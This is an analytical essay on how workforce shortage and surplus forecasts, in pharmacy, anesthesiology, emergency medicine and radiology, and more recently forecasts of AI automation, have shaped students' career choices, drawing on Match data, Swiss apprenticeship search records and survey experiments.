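The shortage of pharmacists around 2000 was real. The Health Resources and Services Administration's *The Pharmacist Workforce* (2000), which Congress had ordered, found that retail prescriptions had risen by 44 percent from 1992 to 1999, and prescriptions per retail pharmacist by 32 percent. Between 15 and 18 percent of pharmacist posts in the armed forces were vacant. Employers were raising salaries and offering signing bonuses. Applications to pharmacy schools had fallen by a third since 1994, and the agency expected the number of pharmacists to grow only from 196,000 to 224,500 by 2010.

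Forecasters then predicted a long shortage. Drug Topics' *Need for R.Ph.s to skyrocket* reported an estimate that the country could be short of as many as 157,000 pharmacists by 2020, equal to 80 percent of the number working in 2000. The estimate came from 24 experts at a conference sponsored by the Pharmacy Manpower Project. They based it on the services that aging patients would need, which is not the same as the number of pharmacists employers would pay for.

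Universities opened new pharmacy schools, especially between 2006 and 2010, although the vacancy rate had already fallen to about 5 percent by 2004, from 8 percent or more a few years earlier. *Looking Ahead to 2030*, a study of pharmacy education, reports that in ten years the number of schools grew from 100 to 141 and the number of graduates per year from 9,812 to 14,556. The number of jobs grew by 20.5 percent between 2002 and 2012, less than the projected 30.1 percent. BLS later projected no job growth for 2018 to 2028.

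Pay reflected the change, with slower wage growth from 2010 to 2019 and nearly flat wages for the next two years, according to *Overemployment and underemployment of part-time pharmacists*. The number of graduates peaked at 14,905 in 2018 and fell to 14,223 in 2021. Since the professional degree usually takes four years, fewer students must have enrolled, or more must have dropped out, from about 2015.

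It is unclear how many students chose pharmacy because of the forecasts. Signing bonuses and rising salaries would have attracted students anyway. The forecasts probably mattered more to universities, which needed reason to believe demand would last before they paid for a new school.

### Why shortage forecasts tend to be too high

The people who commission shortage forecasts often gain from them. A funding agency can ask for a larger budget, universities can ask for more places, and employers can hire from a larger pool. In 2000 the National Research Council recommended that NSF stop producing or sponsoring "official" forecasts of supply and demand, partly to avoid a possible conflict of interest. This can be a problem even when everyone is honest. When the pharmacy study invited public comments, 35 of the 48 responses came from pharmacies, pharmacists and their organizations, and all but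 one of those who addressed the question said there was a shortage. They knew the field best, but most also had a stake in the answer. The same doubt applies when organizations working in AI safety research claim that the field has a talent gap.

Many forecasts also estimate demand without regard to pay. The National Research Council calls these "gap" models, because they project supply and demand separately and report the difference. Suppose employers want 100,000 chemists at a salary of $60,000, but only 90,000 people are willing to do the work. A gap model shows a shortage of 10,000. If pay rises to $66,000, employers might want only 95,000 chemists and 95,000 people might want the jobs, which would end the shortage. Employers who would rather pay $60,000 may still complain of one.

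Gap models also usually leave out people who change fields. The National Research Council cites figures showing that more than half of people with a bachelor's degree in computer science took jobs outside computing, while only a third of people in computing jobs had a computing degree. The number of degrees in such a field is a poor guide to how many workers employers can find.

Teitelbaum argues that anyone worried about the supply of scientists should first ask whether science is an attractive career. He cites an estimate that bioscientists earn about $1 million less over a lifetime than doctors, after 10 to 12 years of training beyond college. In his view, repeated warnings of a shortage could cause one by leading to policies that make these careers worse and drive Americans away.

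The slow response to higher pay is a good argument for forecasting shortages. The economist Ronald Ehrenberg noted that higher salaries for professors would produce more new doctorates only many years later, so a shortage could last for years if nobody acted early. But acting early helps only if the forecast is roughly right, and the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* concluded that accurate forecasts of shortages several years ahead are impossible now and probably always will be. The group still opposed cutting support for graduate students, because it valued the quality of their training and thought the surplus might be temporary. It also described education as an investment that benefits society by more than it costs the government, which is a reason to train more scientists whether or not there is a shortage.

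Others defend the concern about shortages. Agres's *US faces science shortage* reports that the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, later warned of a "troubling decline" in the number of US citizens training in science. Employers that need citizens, such as defense laboratories, can face a shortage even when there are plenty of scientists overall.

Finally, defenders can argue that a forecast failed because people responded to it. This is partly true of pharmacy, where vacancies would have lasted longer without the new schools. The argument is weaker for NSF, since most of the unexpected PhDs of 1993 had enrolled before the warning spread.

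### Why schools grow faster than they shrink

In pharmacy, the number of graduates rose by 48 percent in ten years, then fell by less than 5 percent in the three years after its peak. The decline was slow partly because students who have already enrolled take years to graduate. Schools also have reasons to keep their places filled. A new school needs tuition to pay for the teachers it has hired and the buildings it has put up. In the sciences, a department may keep admitting students even after their job prospects have worsened, because its professors need research assistants.

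Public money can drive the expansion too. *A 15-Year Ecological Comparison for the Hiring Dynamics of Minnesota Pharmacies* explains that in the 1970s the federal government gave pharmacy schools grants based on how many students they enrolled and graduated. The grants ended in 1980, and the number of graduates fell. When the large classes of the 1970s began to retire, there were too few younger pharmacists to replace them, which contributed to the shortage that the new schools of 2006–10 were meant to fix.

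Teitelbaum's *Falling Behind?* describes five such cycles in American science since the Second World War. In each, the government responded to alarm by quickly expanding the supply of scientists. Enthusiasm or demand then faded, and the poor prospects of those who had trained discouraged younger students. A *Physics Today* review of the book notes that the booms and busts often follow rises and falls in government funding. The alarm can return within a decade. In 2002 the head of NASA told Congress that the country lacked scientists and engineers, citing the fall in graduate enrollment since 1993.

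## Surplus and automation forecasts that kept doctors away from specialties

Data on career choices are more precise in medicine than in science or pharmacy. Almost every US doctor picks a specialty in the last year of medical school, through a yearly process called the Match. Students and training programs rank each other, and a computer pairs them in March. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the nonprofit that runs the Match, then publishes how many posts each specialty offered and filled. The effect of a forecast published in summer can therefore appear in the next spring's figures, long before the students finish training.

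Medicine also limits the number of training posts. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, pays for much of the training, and since 1997 the law has capped the number of posts it supports at each existing teaching hospital. Hospitals can add posts at their own expense, and a hospital that has never trained doctors can start with a new allowance, but the number on offer in any one year is fixed in advance. If 1,500 students want 1,000 posts and a gloomy forecast deters 300 of the students, hospitals will still train 1,000 specialists. The forecast reduces the number of specialists trained only if it pushes applicants below the number of posts.

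Even then the posts may not stay empty. NRMP (2026) reports that the 2026 Match left 2,862 of its 44,344 posts open. Hospitals offered 2,581 of these through the Supplemental Offer and Acceptance Program, a few days in which students without a place can apply for what is left. So the numbers of students who apply to a specialty, match into it and start work in it can differ widely in the same year, and only the last affects how many specialists the country will have.

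### The 1980 forecast of 145,000 surplus doctors

In September 1980 the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, a federal committee, forecast that the United States would have 70,000 more doctors than it needed by 1990, and 145,000 more by 2000. The committee had asked panels of experts how much care people with various conditions ought to receive, and converted the answers into numbers of doctors. HRSA (1987) classed this as a "needs-based" method, unlike those that start from the care people actually use. A few months before the forecast, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980) had said that Congress must rely heavily on such estimates in deciding how to support medical education.

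The economist Uwe Reinhardt was skeptical of such forecasts. In a 1981 article quoted in Miller (2022), *Can a Medical Society Really Address Workforce Economics?*, he pointed out that every variable in them depends on many others. A serious model would have to estimate all these relationships together, and he knew of no satisfactory one.

The committee wanted medical schools to admit fewer students. The schools stopped expanding but kept admitting about 16,000 to 17,000 students a year for the next two decades. Hospitals increased the number of doctors in residency by more than half between 1980 and the mid-1990s, partly by recruiting graduates of foreign medical schools. Applications to medical school fell from about 36,000 in 1980 to about 27,000 in 1988, by the AAMC's count, but that was still more than enough to fill every class. The cost of medical school and the appeal of other careers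 may explain the drop just as well as the forecast does.

The forecast gave individual students and hospitals little reason to act. A student who believed it could still expect a secure and well-paid job, and each hospital had as much reason as before to hire more residents. The forecast also lost credibility. Miller's reading list on the subject includes a 1990 paper by Schwartz and Mendelson, "No evidence of an emerging physician surplus", and a 2002 paper by Cooper and colleagues about an impending shortage.

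A surplus forecast for a single specialty is much easier to act on, because a student who has already decided to become a doctor can rank a different specialty and give up almost nothing.

### Anesthesiology after 1994

Anesthesiologists had long worried about attracting enough students, and the worry grew in the late 1980s when their training increased from two years to three. But 1990 to 1993 was their most successful recruiting period ever. By then they had begun to fear a surplus, because managed care, in which insurers limit the treatment they will pay for, seemed likely to reduce the amount of surgery. In August 1993 the specialty's professional society commissioned the consulting firm Abt Associates to estimate how many anesthesiologists the country would need.

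Abt's report, published in September 1994, projected the need for anesthesiologists under several scenarios. It then calculated how many the country should train under different assumptions about retirement ages, working hours and the share of the work done by nurse anesthetists, who are nurses with advanced training in anesthesia (Grogono 2004, *The Abt Report*). Even on the most optimistic projection, programs were training about 30 percent too many people. On the most pessimistic, they should have trained nobody for 16 years. Readers should have seen from such a wide range how little anyone knew, but Grogono recalls that the specialty took the report very seriously.

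The number of new anesthesiologists then fell by more than half, from about 1,800 a year to about 800. Tremper, in *Perfect Storm Survey*, writes that only 143 people matched into anesthesiology in 1996, when the graduating class had more than 1,800. These two figures are often quoted together, which exaggerates the fall. The 143 seems to leave out foreign graduates. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *The Time for Future Doctors to Enter Anesthesiology Is Now* (1998) gives 170 for US medical graduates that year, and a table that skypilot posted on a student forum, in *NRMP Match stats for Anesthesia*, gives 169, or 323 with everyone included. Programs then recruited more people outside the Match, mostly from foreign schools, which brought the class to about 800.

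The timing makes it hard to blame the Abt report for all of this. According to the society's release, the number of US medical graduates choosing anesthesiology fell from 950 in 1991 to 410 in 1995 and 170 in 1996. Grogono had already described a decline in both applicants and posts in an article on the 1994 Match, published months before Abt's report. According to Miller, the share of first-year posts filled in the Match fell to 48.3 percent in anesthesiology in 1996. It also fell in diagnostic radiology, which Abt's report was not about, to 62.6 percent in 1997. Students were turning away from hospital specialties in general, most likely because of managed care and the government's wish for more family doctors, so Abt's report may account for only part of anesthesiology's deeper fall.

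Students could also see that jobs were getting scarcer. The release attributes this to the record class of 1991, which finished training in 1995. Some of its members did not get the excellent positions that earlier graduates had taken for granted, and students quickly concluded that the field was full. Grogono adds that talk of oversupply had itself weakened hiring. Practices and university departments put off recruiting because they expected plenty of cheaper applicants later. The forecast of too few jobs therefore helped cause a temporary lack of jobs, and students responded to that. Without the forecast's effect on hiring, this would look like an ordinary cobweb cycle.

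People already in training responded too. More than 20 percent of the residents who began anesthesiology training in 1994 had left by the start of their third year. Medical school deans advised students against the specialty, and Grogono thinks the deans ultimately had the largest effect. Grogono concludes that recruitment would have fallen significantly without the report, but that the report made the fall deeper and longer. This is the judgment of a former department chair who lived through the decline, but it fits the dates.

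Abt's forecast failed because it underestimated the need for anesthesiologists, not because it was self-defeating. Over the ten years to 2004, programs trained an average of 1,360 anesthesiologists a year, more than in any of Abt's scenarios, and the country still ended up with a shortage. If Abt had been right about the need, there should have been a surplus even after the collapse.

The evidence for a shortage is fairly good. Tremper, another department chair, cites an estimate of roughly 3,000 missing anesthesiologists in the early 2000s. Professional societies have an interest in such numbers, but rising pay also pointed to a shortage. In *Are You Prepared for the Anesthesiologist Shortage?*, published by the operating-room nurses' association AORN, a Mayo Clinic anesthesiologist reports salaries increasing "across the board". The best estimate comes from *Is There a Shortage of Anesthesia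 Providers in the United States?*, a study for the research organization RAND by Daugherty, Fonseca Benito and colleagues (2010). They surveyed anesthesiologists, nurse anesthetists and hospital anesthesia directors about pay, hours and procedures in 2007. They used the answers in a model of supply and demand and estimated a shortage of 3,800 anesthesiologists, or 9.6 percent.

RAND's own forecast shows how easily a projected shortage can become a surplus. Daugherty and colleagues projected a shortage of 4,479 anesthesiologists by 2020 if their number grew by 0.67 percent a year, but a surplus if entry exceeded 2.76 percent. RAND repeated the original survey six years later for the anesthesiologists' society. *The Anesthesiologist Workforce in 2013* (Baird, Daugherty and colleagues, 2014) found that the national shortage had shrunk by about 2,000 full-time doctors, though parts of the Midwest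 and West were still short.

American students had started coming back long before that. The forum table has the number of US MD students matching into anesthesiology rising every year:

| 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 | 253 | 388 | 425 | 549 | 713 | 904 |

*Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match* (Pelletier-Bui, Hopson and colleagues, 2024) gives a popular account of the recovery, in which applicants did not begin to return until data in 2001 forecast a significant shortage. The table is hard to reconcile with this account, although it counts matches and not applicants. Matches had already more than quadrupled by March 2001, and they grew no faster in 2002 than in the two years before. Jobs had become plentiful again, and students seem to have noticed without a forecast.

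Total entry into anesthesiology took much longer to recover than the number of American students entering. By 2000, more than half of graduating anesthesiologists had gone to foreign medical schools, and fewer of these graduates were recruited as Americans returned. *Status of the Anesthesia Workforce in 2011* (Schubert, Eckhout et al., 2012) found that entry was at its highest in more than a decade but still below its 1993 level. Programs no longer lack applicants. In 2018 there were 3,914 candidates for 1,855 posts, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Revival of Reporting Anesthesiology Residency*, and Becker's ASC, a trade publication, reports that programs filled nearly every post in 2026.

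The gap left by doctors who avoided anesthesiology in the mid-1990s was still visible in 2022, when Miller found 36 percent more anesthesiologists aged 60 to 64 than aged 50 to 54, the group who mostly left medical school in those years. Some of the work those doctors would have done has gone to nurses. Daugherty and colleagues had earlier counted about 40,000 anesthesiologists and 39,000 nurse anesthetists, including students. Miller counted 39,390 anesthesiologists and 47,329 nurse anesthetists in 2022. The number of nurse anesthetists may well have grown anyway, since they cost about half as much. But once hospitals have reorganized around them, a shortage can disappear from the vacancy figures without any increase in the number of doctors.

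Anesthesiology is therefore the strongest case in medicine of a forecast that did harm. Entry fell below need, and the shortage lasted well over a decade. The evidence is weakest on cause, because nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without Abt's forecast. Few of today's vacancies can be traced to 1994. *Anesthesiology Residency Matching*, a 2026 paper, attributes the current shortage to an aging population, more surgery and too little funding for residency posts.

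### Emergency medicine after 2021

Emergency medicine grew very fast before anyone forecast a surplus. Between 2001 and 2023, training programs increased from 117 to 287 and posts from 1,001 to 3,010 (Sheng, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook*). Student interest kept pace, and for more than a decade fewer than 30 posts a year went unfilled.

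In 2021 a group led by the American College of Emergency Physicians forecast that the country would have 7,845 too many emergency physicians by 2030. Marco, Courtney and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce*, explain the calculation. They assumed that supply matched demand at the start, then projected both forward under what they judged the most likely conditions:

- training posts would grow by 2 percent a year
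- 3 percent of emergency physicians would leave the workforce each year
- nurse practitioners and physician assistants would handle 20 percent of visits
- visits to emergency departments would be 11 percent higher in 2030 than in 2018

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Gettel, Courtney and Venkatesh (2022) point out in *Emergency Medicine Workforce Entry & Attrition* that if 4 percent of physicians left each year instead of 3 percent, the surplus would be 2,486. That one percentage point removes more than two-thirds of the surplus, and if the relationship is roughly linear, the surplus would vanish at about 4.5 percent. Gettel and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the forecast, used Medicare records to measure how many emergency physicians left between 2013 and 2019. The rate was higher than the forecast assumed, even before the pandemic. The original report included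 the sensitivity analysis, but it drew much less attention than the projected surplus of 7,845.

The journal posted the forecast in August 2021, shortly before students applied for the 2022 Match:

| Match | Posts | Applicants | Filled in the Match | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,840 | 3,734 | 2,826 | 14 |
| 2022 | 2,921 | 3,081 | 2,702 | 219 |
| 2023 | 3,010 | 2,765 | 2,456 | 554 |
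| 2024 | 3,026 | 3,574 | 2,891 | 135 |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 3,753 | 3,003 | 65 |
| 2026 | 3,198 | – | 3,058 | 140 |

The figures up to 2025 come from Sheng and colleagues, and those for 2026 come from the NRMP. The number of applicants fell by 26 percent in two years, and in 2023 nearly half of all programs had at least one unfilled position.

Emergency medicine had too few applicants in 2023 to fill its posts. Some doctors had blamed recruiting, suspecting that a few strong candidates were taking up most of the interviews or that programs were interviewing too few people. Pelletier-Bui and colleagues tested this with data from an interview-scheduling company. They found that two randomly chosen programs had about 10 percent of their interviewees in common in 2021 and 12 percent in 2023, which is normal for a specialty of this size. Even if every program had interviewed every applicant who preferred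 emergency medicine in 2023, nearly 400 posts would have remained empty.

Between 2021 and 2023, the number of empty posts rose by 540, because programs added 170 posts and 370 fewer people matched. New posts therefore account for a little under a third of the rise, and the loss of applicants accounts for the rest. Years of earlier expansion had also used up the surplus of applicants. A specialty with far more applicants than posts could have lost a quarter of them and still filled its posts.

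Why the applicants left is harder to establish. Sielicki, Milman and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring the Evolving Match Environment in Emergency Medicine 2023*, surveyed the leaders of 160 of the 287 programs. When asked why fewer students were applying, 78 percent named concerns about the workforce, 34 percent burnout, 31 percent the work environment, 27 percent COVID-19, 27 percent "boarding" (patients waiting in the emergency department because the hospital has no bed for them) and 15 percent corporate control of the specialty. These are the opinions of program leaders, not of the students who chose other specialties. "Workforce concerns" could also cover more than the forecast, although the forecast was very likely most of it.

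The pandemic is the main rival explanation, but its timing fits poorly. The record 3,734 applicants of 2021 applied in the fall of 2020, during the pandemic. Anesthesiologists also treated many of the sickest COVID-19 patients, yet Miller's chart shows no similar collapse in their specialty. Perhaps the strain on emergency departments took a year or two to affect students on hospital rotations. According to Sheng and colleagues, students who considered emergency medicine but chose something else mention burnout, violence, unpredictable shifts and the job market in interviews. But most of these problems existed in 2019, when applications were rising, whereas the forecast was new.

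Small programs, recently accredited programs and those owned by companies were more likely to have vacancies in 2023. Corporate ownership helps explain which programs had vacancies better than why there were so many, because the least popular programs are left with empty posts whenever applicants are scarce, whatever the cause.

The forecast therefore probably caused much of the drop in applications, but it did not reduce the number of people entering emergency medicine. Pelletier-Bui and colleagues report that the supplemental round filled all but 44 of the 545 posts open in 2023. Adding those doctors to the people who had already matched gives about 2,960 new trainees in the specialty's worst year on record, about 4 percent more than the 2,840 who could have started in 2021, before the forecast.

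The mix of new doctors entering emergency medicine changed. US medical schools award either the MD or the DO (doctor of osteopathic medicine), and MD schools have traditionally supplied most trainees in competitive specialties. The number of final-year MD students who matched into emergency medicine fell from 1,765 in 2021 to 1,274 in 2023, and in 2025 it was 1,377, still 22 percent below 2021. Matches among DO students rose from 790 to 1,078 between 2021 and 2025, and matches among graduates of foreign schools, including Americans, rose from 350 in 2023 to 446 in 2025. These two groups accounted for almost all of the 2024 rebound, when the number of applicants rose by 809 but the number of MD students among them rose by only 49.

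None of this proves that quality fell, because the type of degree is a poor measure of a doctor. In Sielicki and colleagues' survey, 52 percent of program leaders thought the 2023 applicants were worse than the previous year's, and many had ranked people with weaker letters or warning signs such as failed exams. But 78 percent of leaders who used the supplemental round were satisfied with the applicants they found there, and 80 percent rated them above the bottom quarter of their own lists. Any effect on patients would not be visible yet, because most programs last three years and the 2023 class only began independent practice in 2026.

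The forecast had also called for "an organized, collective approach" to balancing the workforce, and that has not happened. Posts grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2026, faster than the 2 percent that led to the surplus. Neither the body that accredits training programs nor any specialty organization has the authority to limit their number. A quarter of program leaders wanted to stop new programs from opening, but any hospital that held back would leave the residents to other hospitals. The 2026 Match had 11 new programs and 130 new posts. In *Match Day 2026* (2026), the American College of Emergency Physicians, which had led the forecast of a surplus five years earlier, celebrated the largest intake ever and added that "all signs point to increasing demand" for emergency care.

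The 2021 forecast has not yet caused a shortage, though if it was wrong, it may have needlessly discouraged some good candidates. If it was right, it has done little to prevent the surplus. Doctors are unsure whether it was right. In a survey that Sheng and colleagues cite, 92 percent of emergency physicians thought they could find a job, but only half expected a desirable one. The case of emergency medicine suggests that applications, and even Match results, are unreliable measures of how many people a forecast has driven out.

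### Radiology and Hinton's prediction

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists has become a standard example of a harmful forecast. In the popular version, the prediction frightened students away, the software replaced no one, and the country now has too few radiologists. Hospitals do use many programs that detect particular problems in scans. Employers are also struggling to hire radiologists, and pay has risen. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, put radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015.

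Students heard the prediction or others like it. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 students at all 17 Canadian medical schools for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019). Only 29 percent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 percent thought it would reduce demand for them. One in six students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said that anxiety about AI had ruled it out. In a British survey by Sit and colleagues a year later, 49 percent of 484 students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Many of those students would never have become radiologists, so the Canadian one-in-six figure is more useful. But it is self-reported, and experiments with other students suggest that beliefs change much more than choices do.

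A specialty with more applicants than posts can lose a sixth of its applicants and still fill its posts. If 1,500 people want 1,100 posts and a sixth leave, 1,250 remain. This is roughly what happened in the United States. Programs have filled nearly all their radiology posts since 2016, and Mousa reports that they offered a record 1,208 in 2025. Hinton's prediction cannot have reduced the number of US radiologists by more than the few posts that stayed empty.

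The dates do not fit the popular version either. Interest in radiology had been falling since about 2010, when new radiologists were having trouble finding work, and it reached its low point in 2015, a year before Hinton spoke. Applications then recovered as the job market did. In an earlier slump, in the late 1990s, more than a third of first-year posts went unfilled in the Match, long before anyone worried about AI. In each period students seem to have followed the jobs. Training takes at least five years after medical school, and most radiologists add another year to specialize. Anyone who changed plans in the fall of 2016 would otherwise have started work in 2022 or 2023, so the prediction cannot explain earlier vacancies.

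A better explanation for the shortage is that the number of scans has grown faster than the number of training posts. Hinton's prediction could have made this worse if hospitals had declined to add radiology posts because they expected AI to do the work. This is the most plausible way the prediction could have done harm, and it would not appear in the share of posts filled. There is no good evidence that it happened, and the record number of posts in 2025 is some evidence against it, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the prediction. Some of the strongest students may also have chosen other specialties, but if so, radiology's high pay will have helped to replace them. Miller found that specialties with higher salaries filled a larger share of their posts with US students in each of four years between 1988 and 2021 (correlations from 0.55 to 0.83).

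Hinton's prediction did not noticeably reduce the number of people entering radiology, so it does not meet the most basic condition for having caused harm. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By one count that Mousa cites, reading scans takes up about a third of a radiologist's working time, and the rest includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans.

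Hinton's 2016 prediction was badly wrong for the students who first heard it, and those who ignored his advice did well. But their success is weak evidence for students choosing now, for whom the prediction could still turn out to be right. AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2016, and a student who matches into radiology in 2027 will not finish training until at least 2032.

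## How students have responded to forecasts about AI

Hinton's advice concerned one medical specialty. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, similar forecasts have covered most office work and reached students in every field. Researchers have measured which jobs young people search for, what they tell pollsters and which subjects they enroll in. The results are hard to interpret because employers also began hiring fewer young people in some of the occupations covered by the forecasts, so students who left those fields may have been responding to the forecasts or to the drop in hiring.

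### What students heard

In February 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a government summit in Dubai that the usual advice to have children learn computer science was now almost completely wrong. He said that AI would let anyone program in ordinary language, and that students would do better to build expertise in fields such as biology, manufacturing or farming. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

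Huang named a subject to avoid and several to prefer, which students can act on. Amodei's forecast covered almost every job a new graduate might take. It gave students some reason to choose nursing or a trade over a desk job, but little reason to prefer one office career to another.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in March 2025 that telling people not to learn programming would come to look like some of the worst career advice ever given. A few months later, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said about AI. BLS, the only one of these forecasters to publish a method, was still projecting fast growth in the number of software developers. Huang and Amodei run companies that profit when customers expect a lot from AI, which is a reason for caution but does not make them wrong.

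### How far exposure scores disagree

A student who distrusts executives might turn to an AI-exposure score, but the answer depends heavily on which one. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six published measures with a seventh that they built themselves. They found that the measures "do not rank jobs similarly". For six of the seven, they list the most exposed occupations:

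| Year | Basis of the score | Two most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers' judgments of which skills machines lack | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
| 2018 | Survey ratings of which tasks suit machine learning | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| 2020 | Overlap between AI patents and job descriptions | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| 2021 | Survey ratings of which human abilities AI can match | Genetic counselor, financial examiner |
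| 2024 | GPT-4's ratings of which tasks a language model can do alone | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| 2026 | Records of what people do with Claude and ChatGPT | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The measures also differ on whether better-paid jobs are safer from automation. On the 2017 score, low-paid jobs are the most exposed. The 2018 score shows no relationship with pay, and in the newer ones exposure rises with salary. A student who consulted the 2017 score would have thought law and teaching were safe from automation, but the 2021 score puts both among the most exposed professions.

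The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. A patent for a sewage-monitoring device and a million requests for help with a lesson plan are both evidence about AI, but they point to different occupations. Age also explains some of the disagreement, since the three oldest scores predate ChatGPT and the language models that now do much of this work.

Steele and Cruz respond by averaging five of the measures. By that average, health care practitioners, such as nurses and pharmacists, have the best combination of high pay and low exposure, and jobs that need a bachelor's degree are the most exposed. Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd assumption, but an average of measures of overlap is still not a forecast of jobs. Their own measure also depends on numbers that they chose. They assumed that AI could do 80 percent of the tasks for which people use Claude most,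 and 5 percent of every task with no recorded use, a group that makes up more than four-fifths of all tasks. The records date from August 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Because exposure scores disagree, students who try to avoid exposed occupations are unlikely to all avoid the same ones. This may limit the harm that any single score can do, much as drivers with different beliefs about traffic spread out over more roads.

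### Apprenticeship searches in Switzerland after ChatGPT

The best evidence that news about AI changed young people's plans comes from Switzerland. About two-thirds of Swiss students start an apprenticeship after compulsory school, at around 15 or 16. They choose among roughly 240 occupations, from bricklaying to office work, and train for three or four years. Many companies advertise apprenticeships on a national website, where students can search by occupation and location. Most students who would start in the summer of 2023 were choosing an apprenticeship when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

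*This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) uses the site's records from January 2021 to June 2023. Each of its 4,611,880 observations is the number of searches for one occupation in one canton (a Swiss state) on one day, covering 196 occupations in 26 cantons over 905 days. The paper compares searches before and after the launch, allowing for the season, the year, the day of the week, school vacations, public holidays and the usual popularity of each occupation.

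| Type of occupation | Number of occupations | Change in searches after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 196 | −7.9% |
| Manual | 141 | −5.4% |
| Cognitive | 55 | −14.2% |
| Routine manual | 46 | −3.0% |
| Non-routine manual | 95 | −6.5% |
| Routine cognitive | 20 | −18.4% |
| Non-routine cognitive | 35 | −11.8% |

Searches fell most for occupations whose work ChatGPT seemed most able to do. They fell by 15.1 percent in the quarter of occupations that require the most skill in the local language, and by 5.3 percent in the quarter that require the least. For mathematics, they fell by 6.1 percent in the most demanding quarter and 12.7 percent in the least demanding. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote fluently but were bad at arithmetic, so students seem to have had a fair idea of what it could do. Searches also fell more for occupations rated safe on the 2017 exposure score than for those rated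 risky.

Employers did not advertise fewer apprenticeships. The estimated change was a rise of 0.3 vacancies on an average of 8.4 per occupation and canton, too small to distinguish from no change. The study is valuable because students lost interest while the number of places held steady. The students saw a new product and many articles about the work it might replace, and drew their own conclusions about jobs three or four years away, rather than responding to a published forecast.

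### How much the Swiss comparison can show

Goller and colleagues found no sign that searches were already falling in the weeks before ChatGPT's launch. An earlier decline would have weakened their before-and-after comparison. Searches fell immediately after the launch, and the drop grew over the first weeks, which fits the spread of news about ChatGPT.

The size of the overall drop is less certain. The model includes a separate average for each year, which accounts for changes in the number of school-leavers. But all of 2023 came after the launch, so the model cannot separate an effect of ChatGPT from an ordinary difference between 2023 and earlier years. If these are calendar years, as the wording suggests, the 7.9 percent comes almost entirely from December 2022, when searches were lower than expected from December 2021 and the rest of 2022. Anything else unusual about that month, such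 as the men's soccer World Cup, which ran until December 18, would also count as an effect of ChatGPT. The main estimate is therefore much better evidence of an immediate drop than of the long-lasting decline that Goller and colleagues describe.

The gap between cognitive and manual occupations, about 9 percentage points, is more convincing because a World Cup or a smaller school cohort should reduce searches for office jobs and for bricklaying by about the same proportion. The researchers put this comparison in an appendix because ChatGPT may have unsettled students who were considering manual jobs too. If it did, the gap understates the effect on cognitive jobs.

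Even the estimate of the gap has weaknesses. The 18.4 percent figure for routine cognitive jobs is based on only 20 occupations, and the plausible range is from about 5 to more than 30 percent. Many occupations in small cantons must also have had no searches on a given day. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers presumably added a constant before taking logs. Adding a constant makes the same percentage fall look smaller in rarely searched occupations than in popular ones. If office jobs were searched more often, part of the gap could be an artifact of this method.

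According to Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation*, the government reformed the basic commercial apprenticeship in 2023, the year these students would have started. The reform may have put some of them off, but it is a poor explanation for a drop that began at the end of November, because students had been looking since the summer.

The 8 percent drop in searches that December also may not have led to a similar drop in signed contracts. Nearly all 15-year-olds still had to do something after school, and some may have searched less because they were confused, then chosen the same apprenticeship they would have chosen anyway. In an earlier study, two of the three researchers had found that a burst of good publicity for certain occupations raised searches and then the number of contracts signed the next year. That finding makes an effect on contracts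 plausible here, but does not measure one.

Later evidence is mixed. Swissinfo reports that in a 2024 survey, commercial apprenticeships became significantly less popular for the first time in six years, while hairdressing and health care assistance moved into the top ten. Martina Mousson of gfs.bern, the institute that ran the survey, called the link to AI "still speculative". Only a quarter of the young people surveyed thought AI would reduce their own opportunities, although more than 40 percent worried that their skills might become irrelevant.

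### What people would give up for a safer job

Survey experiments can measure how much people dislike the risk of automation, because the researchers set the risk themselves. In Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter's *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (2024), almost 6,000 people chose between career paths that differed in pay, automation risk and other features. Each person made seven choices on behalf of an imaginary 40-year-old child of their own, according to Gschwendt's slides on the experiment, *How Scary is Automation Risk?* (2024). On average, they would have accepted a salary cut of almost 20 percent of the median wage in return for a risk 10 percentage points lower. Men, younger people, the better educated and those comfortable with risk would have given up less.

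These numbers are very large. If they were literally true, workers would accept a permanent pay cut of a fifth to avoid a one-in-ten chance of having to change occupation. People probably exaggerate when the salary is imaginary, and parents may want more security for their children than the children want for themselves.

Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, put similar questions to people making the choice for themselves. They added an experiment to an official Swiss survey in early 2025 and analyzed answers from 7,285 students aged 13 to 16. Each student chose three times between two training programs. The programs differed in monthly pay (6,500 to 7,500 Swiss francs), the share of tasks workers would do with generative AI (10, 40 or 70 percent), the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years (10, 30 or 50 percent),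 and whether workers would have continuing education.

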